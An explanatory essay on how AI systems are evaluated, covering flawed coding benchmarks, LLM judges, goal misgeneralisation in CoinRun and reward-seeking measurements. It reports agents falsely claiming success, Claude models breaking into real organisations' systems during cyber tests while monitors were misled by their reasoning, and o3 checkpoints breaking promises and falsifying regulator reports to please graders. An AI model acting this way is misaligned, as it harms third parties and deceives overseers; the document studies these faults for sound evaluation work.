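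Some models remember the problems, which come from public projects whose code many companies use for training. OpenAI had one model question three others, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each of the three reproduced details of some tasks or their fixes from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the project had added it in about version 4.1. With a flawed test like this, agents pass if they remember the original solution and fail if they only solve the stated problem.

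The tests also pass some code that the projects' maintainers would reject. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. Their reviews were not always consistent with earlier decisions, as they approved only 68% of the original human fixes, which the projects had already accepted. After adjusting for this inconsistency, METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that pass the tests.

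Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code, and these are faults the benchmark missed. Others worked but were badly written, and the benchmark was not meant to measure code quality. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and they had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments, as a human developer would have.

METR also had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, and they found a wrongly rejected change for only 1 of 27 problems. This is consistent with OpenAI's audit, which concentrated on the problems most likely to have flawed tests.

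OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, as in SWE-bench Verified, and others were so incomplete that a partial fix could pass. Engineers found incomplete tests in 9.4% of tasks, while an AI-assisted review found them in 4.1%. The top score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

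Both benchmarks reuse tests that developers wrote to check one particular change. Those developers already knew the new function's name, so it didn't matter to them if a test depended on it. OpenAI now recommends that experienced developers write new tasks and tests specifically for benchmarks, and notes that AI agents have made flawed tests much easier to find.

Two coding scores for the same model may also differ because of the surrounding software and run limits. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 problems because they don't run reliably on its computers, in some cases because their tests need internet access. When Epoch AI improved its tools and test environments and raised its limits on run length in February 2026, the scores of the models it re-tested rose significantly.

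### Reference answers that go out of date

Some graders rely on stored answers, which can go out of date, as the one about Bulgaria's currency did. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this happens in five popular sets of factual questions. One set still gives China as the world's most populous country, although India has overtaken it.

They picked out the questions whose answers can change over time and used web searches to find the current answers. In July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers to these questions differed from the current ones. They then measured how often this caused a false alarm:

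```
misleading rate = (current answers that the grader marks wrong)
                  / (all time-sensitive questions)
```

The rate ranged from about 8% to 24% across the eight models tested, and GPT-4o mini had some of the highest rates. Outdated benchmarks can therefore make models with more current knowledge look worse than they are.

The estimates of outdated answers are rough. When people checked a sample of the search results, about 90% of the answers matched the evidence found, so some of the apparent changes are search errors. The 64% figure for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from 2019, looks particularly doubtful because it would mean that nearly two-thirds of the time-sensitive answers had reversed in six years.

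BoolQ also supplies a passage with each question, and the passage can be outdated too. Jiang and colleagues found that models agreed more with the old answers when they received the passage. It is debatable whether such an answer is wrong, because it may be correct if the task is to understand the passage, but not if the task is to state a fact about the world today.

Adding a date to each answer removes some of this ambiguity. "China was the most populous country in 2015" stays true even though China is no longer the most populous. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) presents 1,913 Japanese claims, each with a verdict that applies to a stated date. The verdicts stay valid for that date, but they can't be used to test whether a model knows what is true now. Some of the models tested ignored the date, so a wrong answer may reflect that rather than a lack of knowledge.

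### Language models as judges

Many tasks have no single reference answer, so benchmark developers often use a language model to judge whether the agent's work succeeded. The model can accept a solution nobody anticipated, but it can also accept an agent's incorrect claim of success.

An agent may claim to have completed a task when it has not. For example, an airline agent may tell a customer that it has sent a refund when the database contains no refund. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success and studied it in 9,876 recorded episodes from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. False success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks.

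Five language models then judged a sample of about 300 episodes. Advani used AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation, to measure how well they separated false successes from real ones. No judge scored above 0.65 with any of the instructions Advani tried, including ones to work through the conversation step by step and to use a checklist. Giving the judges the full description of the correct result did not help much either.

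The judges seem to have relied on the agents' confident language. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best judge, improved from 0.58 to 0.64 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. A simple classifier that counts words and phrases scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not trained on. If people could review only 10% of the episodes, the classifier's selection would include 72% of the false successes, while the best judge's would include 13%.

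The comparison favours the classifier because it was trained on labelled episodes from the same benchmark and the judges were not. When it was trained on airline tasks and tested on shop tasks, or the reverse, its score fell to about 0.7. At the 10% setting, half of the episodes it flagged were false alarms. It is useful for deciding which episodes a person should check, but it could not replace the database comparison.

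Newer judges can do much better, at least on some tasks. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Terra with human judges on 80 computer-use tasks. The model had a list of requirements for each task, and a task passed if any one of three attempts met all of them. It agreed with the human judges on 75 tasks and failed the other five, which they had passed. It therefore passed only 15 tasks where people passed 20, a considerable error for anyone who wants to measure the success rate. The newer model, the itemised requirements and the different tasks may each explain why the agreement was better than in Advani's study, but the two results don't show which of them made the difference.

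A judge's errors also depend on what it can observe. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) classifies the mistakes of judges that assess agents operating a phone. These judges reject correct work when a changed setting isn't visible on the screen, or when they focus on the last screenshot and miss an earlier step. They accept failures when the final screen looks roughly right, or when the agent has ignored a condition such as "cheapest".

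Judges can go out of date as the systems they evaluate improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three language models, each in three ways, to pick the correct answer from a pair of answers to a maths problem. The training answers came from older, weaker models such as Gemma 2. All nine judges were less accurate on answers from stronger and mostly newer models such as Gemma 3.

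Training the judges on the stronger models' answers instead improved their accuracy on such answers by up to 7.6 percentage points. These judges were also about as good as the old ones at judging the weaker models' answers, so a benchmark's developers could replace an old judge without losing much accuracy on earlier systems. To do so, they would need new answers that a person or a reliable program had already marked. Singh and colleagues could use problems with known solutions, but the tasks that most need a judge usually don't have them.

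### When the test environment is not isolated

A grader that checks only the final result can miss harm that an agent does along the way. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues on τ-bench, where agents broke procedure in 27% to 78% of reported successes, for example by skipping a required policy check. The grader passed these runs because the final database was correct.

Some cybersecurity tests had a similar gap with more serious consequences. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during such tests. Each test gave the model a fictional scenario and the task of retrieving a piece of secret information, called a flag, from a target machine. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

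In an isolated simulation, any route to the flag is harmless, so finding the flag is a reasonable measure of success. Once the environment was connected to real systems, an agent could break into somebody's computer on the way to the flag and still be counted as successful. None of the instructions listed the systems the agent was allowed to attack. The measure was designed for an isolated environment, much as the lane check was designed for roads without cones.

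The configuration error only partly explains what happened. Anthropic initially described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, but later concluded that the models had also behaved badly. They tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and they continued with the task even when doing so could cause harm. One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. Another stopped when it realised the systems were real, but usually continued when Anthropic re-ran parts of the episode.

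Anthropic also tested whether monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have detected the incidents. They would have missed the most serious one, because the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation and the monitors also treated this as true. Advani's judges made a similar mistake when they relied on an agent's closing message instead of checking the database.

Anthropic has since added a test in which the agent cannot reach the flag without leaving the permitted systems, so the right behaviour is to stop without it. A grader that only checks for the flag would fail an agent that did this.

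## Specifying correct behaviour when the goal is learned

The developers of a benchmark can add a rule against attacking other people's computers once they realise they want one. A learned goal is harder to correct because nobody wrote it down in full. The system acquired it from data, demonstrations or rewards, which show what people wanted in the training context but don't settle what they want elsewhere. For example, a car that has only copied drivers in ordinary traffic might have learned to follow the painted lane or to follow the road layout, since both goals fit every example. At roadworks, where the two may conflict, a tester needs to know which goal people intended and which one the car learned.

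### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on this game by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. Getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end therefore required the same behaviour and earned the same score, so no number of tests on such levels could distinguish the two goals.

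The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which the goal that people give a system is an imperfect substitute for what they want. The agents in CoinRun learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct.

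Checking only whether the agent got the coin, an obvious oracle for the new levels, misses many faults. In their paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that only moves and jumps to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The coin often lies on the way, so most of the agent's passes were probably accidents.

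Langosco and colleagues also let agents pass through the wall at the end of the level. The agent ran through it in all 114 cases, which suggests that it had learned "move right" and not "reach the wall". But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, with no discernible difference when a coin was present. A single training run had thus produced one substitute for the coin in the agent's behaviour and another in its reward estimates.

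An agent may score low because it has the wrong goal or simply because it is lost. To distinguish these cases, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following a rule of movement without one. In a small grid, one agent walked to the place where its target used to be, and its path was about eight million times as probable under the assumption that it had a goal. For an agent that got stuck, the assumption of no goal fitted better. The calculation soon becomes infeasible in larger environments. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. Its definition concerns only behaviour and does not require the system to represent a goal internally.

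The agent in CoinRun was clearly meant to reach the coin, so a tester can call its behaviour wrong. The intended goal is unclear in another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. That was a mistake if the designers wanted it to reach lines, but not if they wanted it to reach yellow things, and the training reward fits both goals. A tester would have to settle which goal was intended before giving a verdict.

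### Separating the goals during training

The simplest remedy is to train on cases where the goals differ. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why including rare cases in training may not be enough. In one of its games, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the levels, and the mouse scores 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can produce this mouse.

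Their remedy is to concentrate on levels with high regret:

```
regret = best possible score in the level − agent's score in the level
```

For the corner-seeking mouse, regret is 0 in ordinary levels and 1 in levels where the cheese has moved. A second program searches for high-regret levels and includes them in training more often. The researchers prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is small will score close to the best possible average on any mixture of the levels the search covers.

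The method helped in practice but was not reliable. Random sampling worked only when the goals differed in about 10% of the training levels in two of the three games, and about 1% in the third. The regret-based methods usually needed fewer such levels, and all of them worked at 1% in the cheese game. In a game with keys and chests, one version did worse than random sampling. It estimated the best possible score from the agent's own earlier attempts, which seldom did well when chests were scarce.

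The proof assumes a reliable reward in the levels where the goals differ, which is easy to provide for a mouse and a piece of cheese. At the roadworks, a reliable reward requires somebody to have already decided that cones take priority over painted lines, and that decision was the missing information.

Armstrong and colleagues let their agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, without rewarding it there. An algorithm then generated two goals that fitted the training rewards: getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at one picture for each goal and chose the coin. After more training on that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of the new levels. A cautious version, which pursued the average of both goals without human input, got it in 65.42%. The human choice was useful, but only because the intended goal was one of the two candidates. The researchers' company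 owns the algorithm and they tested it on only one game, so it is hard to tell how often it would find the right candidates elsewhere.

Testers could also try to predict which goal a system will have learned. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to find objects such as a red cross in a maze, some of them on two different objects in turn. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects, using 276 pairs. The agents' choices were consistent enough that a simple ranking of the objects, fitted to some of an agent's choices, predicted which object it would prefer in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Agents trained on two objects often remained attracted to features of the first after training on the second.

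Brown and Young then built a model with ten variables per agent that predicts these choices from the training history alone. Even when they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the choices of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tried. Shape usually influenced their agents more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so there seems to be no general rule about which feature an agent will follow. These results come from small mazes and one type of network. A tester could use a good prediction to decide which situations to try first, but not to decide which choice is right.

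### Do language models have the same problem?

Goal misgeneralisation can occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model from 2021, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had two unknown values, which the model had to ask for before answering. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" The examples were consistent both with asking only for the values needed and with always asking something before answering.

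*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that known cases of goal misgeneralisation are weak evidence about advanced systems. Many involve very simple systems, and none comes close to being catastrophic. A current language model can easily explain why an agent that earns points for opening chests should not hoard keys. A system that understands instructions this well may not have to guess its goal from rewards.

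That is a good reason not to generalise from CoinRun to every system, but a model can explain the right goal and still act differently. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that always succeeded in a maze where it had to fetch a key to open a door. In other mazes, objects that looked like goals but served no purpose still influenced its behaviour. The study suggests that the model associates keys with progress in games. The fault is mild, but it occurred even though the agent had a written description of its task. Research on reward-seeking has found that more capable models can also know exactly what their developers want and do something else.

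### Defining failure for the whole system

Testers can avoid specifying the exact goal by checking for outcomes that almost nobody wants. Stocco, Weiss, Calzana and Tonella did this when they counted only collisions and departures from the road in their tests of SelfOracle. They define misbehaviour more broadly, as any violation of the whole car's requirements that results from the driving network's outputs. These requirements can include a comfortable ride, for example one without jerky steering or harsh braking.

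Such a check still applies after retraining and doesn't require knowing the learned goal. For the same reason, it often can't detect a wrong goal. In CoinRun, the equivalent of a crash is touching a monster or getting stuck. An agent that skilfully runs past the coin does neither, so it passes. At the roadworks, a car that drives slowly into an empty closed lane also passes if it hits nothing.

*Implementing and evaluating safety metrics for CAVs*, Connected Places Catapult's report for the UK's Department for Transport on connected and autonomous vehicles, concludes that neither collisions nor time-to-collision is an adequate measure of safety by itself. Time-to-collision is the distance to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so a 20-metre gap closing at 10 metres a second gives two seconds. This measure catches some near misses, but it can't show that a car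 with no others nearby is in the wrong lane.

System-level checks can also raise false alarms. If another driver hits a car that has correctly stopped at a red light, the collision counts as a failure even though the car did nothing wrong. A car may also be right to leave the road to let an ambulance pass. Any oracle for a self-driving car should include crash checks because they detect the worst outcomes with little effort, but they leave most of the intended behaviour unspecified.

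### Learning the oracle from people

People can often recognise good driving without being able to define it. Jahangirova and colleagues used this ability to develop the driving-quality check whose limits worked on one car but raised false alarms on another. They took 126 measures from research on assessing human drivers, applied 26 of them to simulated drives, and compared the results with ratings from 63 people who had watched videos. Jahangirova's 2025 keynote talk, *Oracle Generation for Autonomous Driving*, describes the remaining steps, which are to keep the measures that correlate most strongly with the ratings and use deliberately faulty driving models to turn them into pass-or-fail oracles.

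An oracle that learns from ratings can misgeneralise just as an agent can. Suppose that, in ordinary traffic, viewers give high ratings to cars that stay near the centre of their lane. Distance from the lane centre and distance from where traffic should be then both correlate well with good driving. At the roadworks, the two measures differ by nearly three metres. If the developers chose the measure based on the painted lane, their oracle will reject a car that the same viewers would praise.

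The remedy is to collect ratings in the new context. This may be practical, because watching a video of roadworks takes a few minutes and most adults know what cones mean. But viewers can judge only what the video shows, so they would not notice if a car detected a pedestrian at the last possible moment and stopped smoothly by luck. Training a system on people's judgements adds another danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

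### Treating the written reward as evidence

When developers have written a reward, they can treat it as evidence about what they wanted and not as a complete definition. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed this in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They assume that a designer chooses a reward because it leads to good behaviour in the training environment, which says little about other environments. In a simplified notation, with w for the reward that the designer wrote and g for a goal that the designer may have intended:

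```
P(g | w) ∝ P(w | g) · P(g)
P(w | g) = exp(β · V(w, g)) / Σ exp(β · V(w′, g))
```

P(g) is the probability of goal g before anyone sees the reward. V(w, g) is how good the behaviour that reward w produces in training would be if g were the goal. The sum runs over every reward w′ that the designer could have written. β measures how carefully the designer chooses. The choice is random when β is 0, and when β is high the designer nearly always picks a reward that works well in training.

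Suppose the goal in CoinRun could be to get the coin, reach the right-hand end, or stay at the start, and the designer can write a reward for any of these. In the training levels, rewarding the coin and rewarding the end send the agent to the same place, so each of these rewards has a value of 1 if the goal is the coin or the end, and 0 if the goal is to stay at the start. Suppose also that all three goals are equally likely beforehand, β is 2, and the designer writes the reward for the coin.

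| Possible goal | Chance that the designer writes "coin" | Probability of the goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | 47% | 45% |
| Reach the right-hand end | 47% | 45% |
| Stay at the start | 11% | 10% |

The written reward nearly rules out staying at the start as the goal but does not distinguish between the other two goals, because the formula uses only the reward's performance in training, not its wording. A designer who writes "coin" probably means the coin, so a developer who trusts the wording can give that goal a higher prior probability.

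A tester could use the result as an oracle with three verdicts. An agent that collects the moved coin and then runs to the end passes, because its behaviour satisfies both of the likely goals. An agent that stays at the start fails, because it satisfies neither. If an agent runs past the coin to the end, it satisfies only one of the goals, and a person should be asked which verdict is right. Asking that one question would have caught the fault in CoinRun.

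Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the method for planning. In one of their examples, the designer writes a reward function for a map without lava, and the agent then encounters lava on a new map. The reward function is consistent with any value for lava, so an agent that plans for the worst plausible reward goes around the lava. Such caution can be impractical, because a car that avoided everything its designers had not considered would stop at an unfamiliar traffic cone.

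The result also depends on the assumed set of possible goals. If the designer wanted the coin but also wanted the monsters left unharmed, none of the three goals in the table is right. Their probabilities still add up to 100%, and the three-verdict oracle would accept an agent that kills every monster on its way to the coin and the end. More data would not reveal the omission, because the formula can only move probability between the goals on the list. In the lava example, the method works because a possible reward can assign a value to lava.

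### Rules from stakeholders and ethical theories

Some disagreements about correct behaviour concern values, so better evidence about one designer's intention would not settle them. In *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues propose writing oracles from ethical theories and letting the people affected correct them. Their example is a self-driving car that must respond to an approaching ambulance.

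In deontological ethics, an action is right if it follows certain rules or duties. The corresponding oracle gives each action a value and compares the car's action with the best one available:

```
pass  if  value(best action) − value(car's action) ≤ ε
```

In the example, blocking the ambulance has a value of −1, damaging another car −0.5 and hitting a person −2, and the tolerance ε is 0.2. If the car blocks the ambulance because giving way would damage another car, it fails, because giving way was the best action and its value was 0.5 higher, which exceeds ε. If giving way would have meant hitting a pedestrian, blocking the ambulance was the best action and the car passes.

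A consequentialist oracle instead adds up the weighted effects on everyone involved. It might accept blocking the ambulance in the first scene if the patient is stable and the collision would injure somebody. For virtue ethics, Akintunde and colleagues compare the car with an ideal driver. A tester could learn that driver's behaviour from driving records, using accidents as examples of what not to do. This brings back the original problem, because records without roadworks don't show what the ideal driver would do near them.

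Stakeholders then review a selection of passed and failed tests. When they disagree with a verdict, the test becomes a counterexample and a learning algorithm adjusts the oracle. The process ends when stakeholders no longer object to the verdicts, even if the car still fails some tests.

Different stakeholders can have different oracles. Suppose a car owner assigns a value of −1.2 to damaging another car. Blocking the ambulance is then the best action in the first scene, and the car passes a test that it failed under the original values. Akintunde and colleagues want to give people, including those with little influence over the design, precise cases to negotiate about. They do not try to resolve such conflicts. Their initial proposal includes no experiments, but it would suit the roadworks with scattered cones, where the engineers disagree about what the rule should be.

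### When people's criteria change

Learning from ratings and inverse reward design both assume that people have an intention that these methods can recover. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) challenges this assumption. In the study, nine practitioners graded a language model's outputs with a tool that turns criteria into automatic checks. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but their criteria changed as they graded. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and conclude that people cannot fully settle their criteria before seeing outputs.

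For example, a manager asks for summaries of at most 50 words and on Monday rejects one of 90 words. By Tuesday, the manager has noticed that the short summaries leave out prices, and accepts 90 words. An oracle trained on Monday's verdicts now rejects what the manager wants. Perhaps on Monday a 90-word summary with prices was neither acceptable nor unacceptable, because the manager had never considered one. In that case, the set C of correct states had a gap, and inverse reward design would assign probabilities to goals that nobody yet had.

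The manager may have wanted useful summaries all along and only found out later what that required. Regrading can help check this. If the manager now calls Monday's rejection a mistake, the aim was probably stable and the criterion expressed it poorly. If the manager says the rejection was right on Monday, the aim has changed.

Testing can also work when the intended behaviour changes. Developers can record who set each criterion and when, regrade a sample of old outputs after every change, and stop using verdicts based on an abandoned version of a criterion. Akintunde and colleagues' review process suits this approach because a new counterexample can reopen it at any time. Some criteria, such as the rule that a car must not hit pedestrians, are also very unlikely to change as people watch more videos.

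These replies are weaker when the system itself influences people's criteria. Someone who reads a thousand summaries without prices may stop expecting prices, so that the criterion moves towards what the system does, as the robot vacuum cleaner's adapted tests did. Graders who have not seen the earlier outputs could help detect this. People's judgements can still serve as an oracle despite criteria drift, but they reflect the criteria held at a particular time and need regular checks.

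### Models that side with the grader

Even if people agree on the goal and label every training example correctly, a system may learn to satisfy whoever does the labelling. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a version of this for systems that answer questions. When the labels are correct, giving the true answer and giving the answer the evaluator would give are both optimal policies in training. The two policies can differ on questions that are too hard for the evaluator, where people most need the truth.

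Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured something similar in real language models. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader's preferences. They studied checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run trained capabilities and included no safety training.

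Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been a poor test, since a capable model may recognise the set-up and choose the answer that makes it look good. The researchers therefore changed what the model had learned:

1. They described a fictional world in which the grader wants one thing and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite.
2. A language model expanded each authority's preference into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and style guides. The documents described preferences but never how an AI model responds to them.
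3. They trained one copy of the checkpoint on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour.

The authorities' preferences must conflict. In early trials that gave only one authority's preference, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain programming style and inferred that the leadership wanted it too.

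In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can finish the work only by using it. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint mostly did what the grader rewarded, whether or not the leadership wanted the same thing. In one run, the model wrote in its reasoning that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then wrote that the grader's tests would fail unless it finished the task, and it broke its commitment. The same pattern appeared in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

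For choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, Højmark and colleagues compare the copies with log-odds, where R is the share of runs that have a given feature:

```
gap = logit(R when the grader wants the feature and the other authority doesn't)
    − logit(R when the preferences are swapped)
logit(R) = ln(R / (1 − R))
```

Unlike a difference in percentages, this measure doesn't shrink when the shares are close to 0% or 100%. For the promises in the table, it is about 0.7 at the early checkpoint and 4.2 at the late one. The gap in the grader's favour over each of the other three authorities grew during training, averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks. Gaps between those other authorities changed comparatively little, so the late checkpoint had not simply become more responsive to authorities in general.

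The method also gave mostly correct results on models whose preferences the researchers already knew, although it did less well on one they had trained to please users. They then tried it on a model that another organisation's training had taught to cheat on programming tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 before that training.

The evidence for an increase over time comes from a single training run, most of the tasks were short, and the trend was unclear on some of them. The measurements also come from copies with extra training, which may have changed more than the intended facts. On the early checkpoint, for instance, both sets of documents made broken promises much rarer, probably because all the documents discussed honesty. The comparison between early and late checkpoints is more reliable than any single percentage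 because both checkpoints received the same documents.

### What a passed test says about the goal

A test result is evidence about a system's goal only if different goals make different results likely. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

```
odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | intended goal) / P(pass | pleasing the grader)
```

Suppose an honesty test rewards honesty, and a model passes 95% of the time whether it has the intended goal or the goal of pleasing the grader. The likelihood ratio is 1, so even a thousand passes do not change the odds. Now suppose the model has learned that the grader rewards finishing the task. A model with the intended goal still keeps its promise 95% of the time, while one whose goal is to please the grader keeps it 13% of the time, as the late checkpoint did. The likelihood ratio is now about 7, and a single kept promise raises the probability that the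 model has the intended goal from 50% to 88%.

Ordinary tests are usually uninformative, because developers design graders to reward the behaviour they want. This makes reward-seeking harder to remove than the fault in CoinRun, where moving some of the coins penalises an agent that always runs to the right. But a model that works out what the grader rewards will adjust to the new cases and score well on those too, so more varied training may leave its goal unchanged.

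Passed tests still help predict behaviour under similar conditions. A model that keeps its promises in a thousand graded tasks will probably keep them in the next one, whatever its goal is. The prediction becomes doubtful when the grader is absent, makes mistakes or rewards something else, and these are also the conditions in which people find it hardest to check the result.

### Testing for honesty

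If tests can't establish a system's goal, testers may at least want accurate reports of what the system did. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, suggest treating dishonest reports as software faults. They define an honesty bug as an explicit claim that conflicts with the system's own judgement when it makes the claim:

```
honesty bug  if  faithful reporting is required
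             and, for some statement p, claim(p) ≠ judgement(p)
```

Suppose an agent notes in its reasoning that a test failed, but reports that all the tests passed. This is an honesty bug, whereas if the agent had misread the log and believed that every test passed, its report would be false but honest. The definition also excludes a player who lies in a game that allows lying, and a model that corrects itself before it answers. It doesn't cover omissions or misleading hints, so an agent that hid a failure by not mentioning it would not meet the definition.

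The oracle problem here is to determine what the system judged. Xiao and colleagues count the original reasoning text as direct evidence, assuming it reflects the judgement. The late o3 checkpoint's broken promise would be a clear case, because its reasoning contained a plan to promise not to use the tool and then use it. But reasoning text can be incomplete. Xiao and colleagues cite a report in which a Qwen model tried to upload data to an outside system even though its reasoning described answering without tools.

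Many companies don't release the model's original reasoning, and a summary doesn't count as direct evidence. Testers can instead ask follow-up questions and infer the model's judgement from the answers, but its judgement may have changed since the original claim, or the question itself may have influenced the answer. If the evidence is insufficient, Xiao and colleagues want the verdict to be "inconclusive". A log showing a failed test proves the agent's report was false, but not that it was dishonest.

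They have not yet tested any of this. One proposed experiment would hide models' available reasoning from an oracle that relies on follow-up questions, then compare the oracle's verdicts with that reasoning. They also recommend reporting inconclusive cases separately, since otherwise a model would seem to become more honest when it reveals less of its reasoning. They warn against training a model directly on the reasoning that the oracle reads, because the model may learn to hide what it is doing.

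Even if the car had learned the wrong goal, a person could stop it at the roadworks if it honestly reported that it was following the painted lane into a closed area. But honesty tests are graded too, so a reward-seeking model could pass one just because it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned this about the grader.
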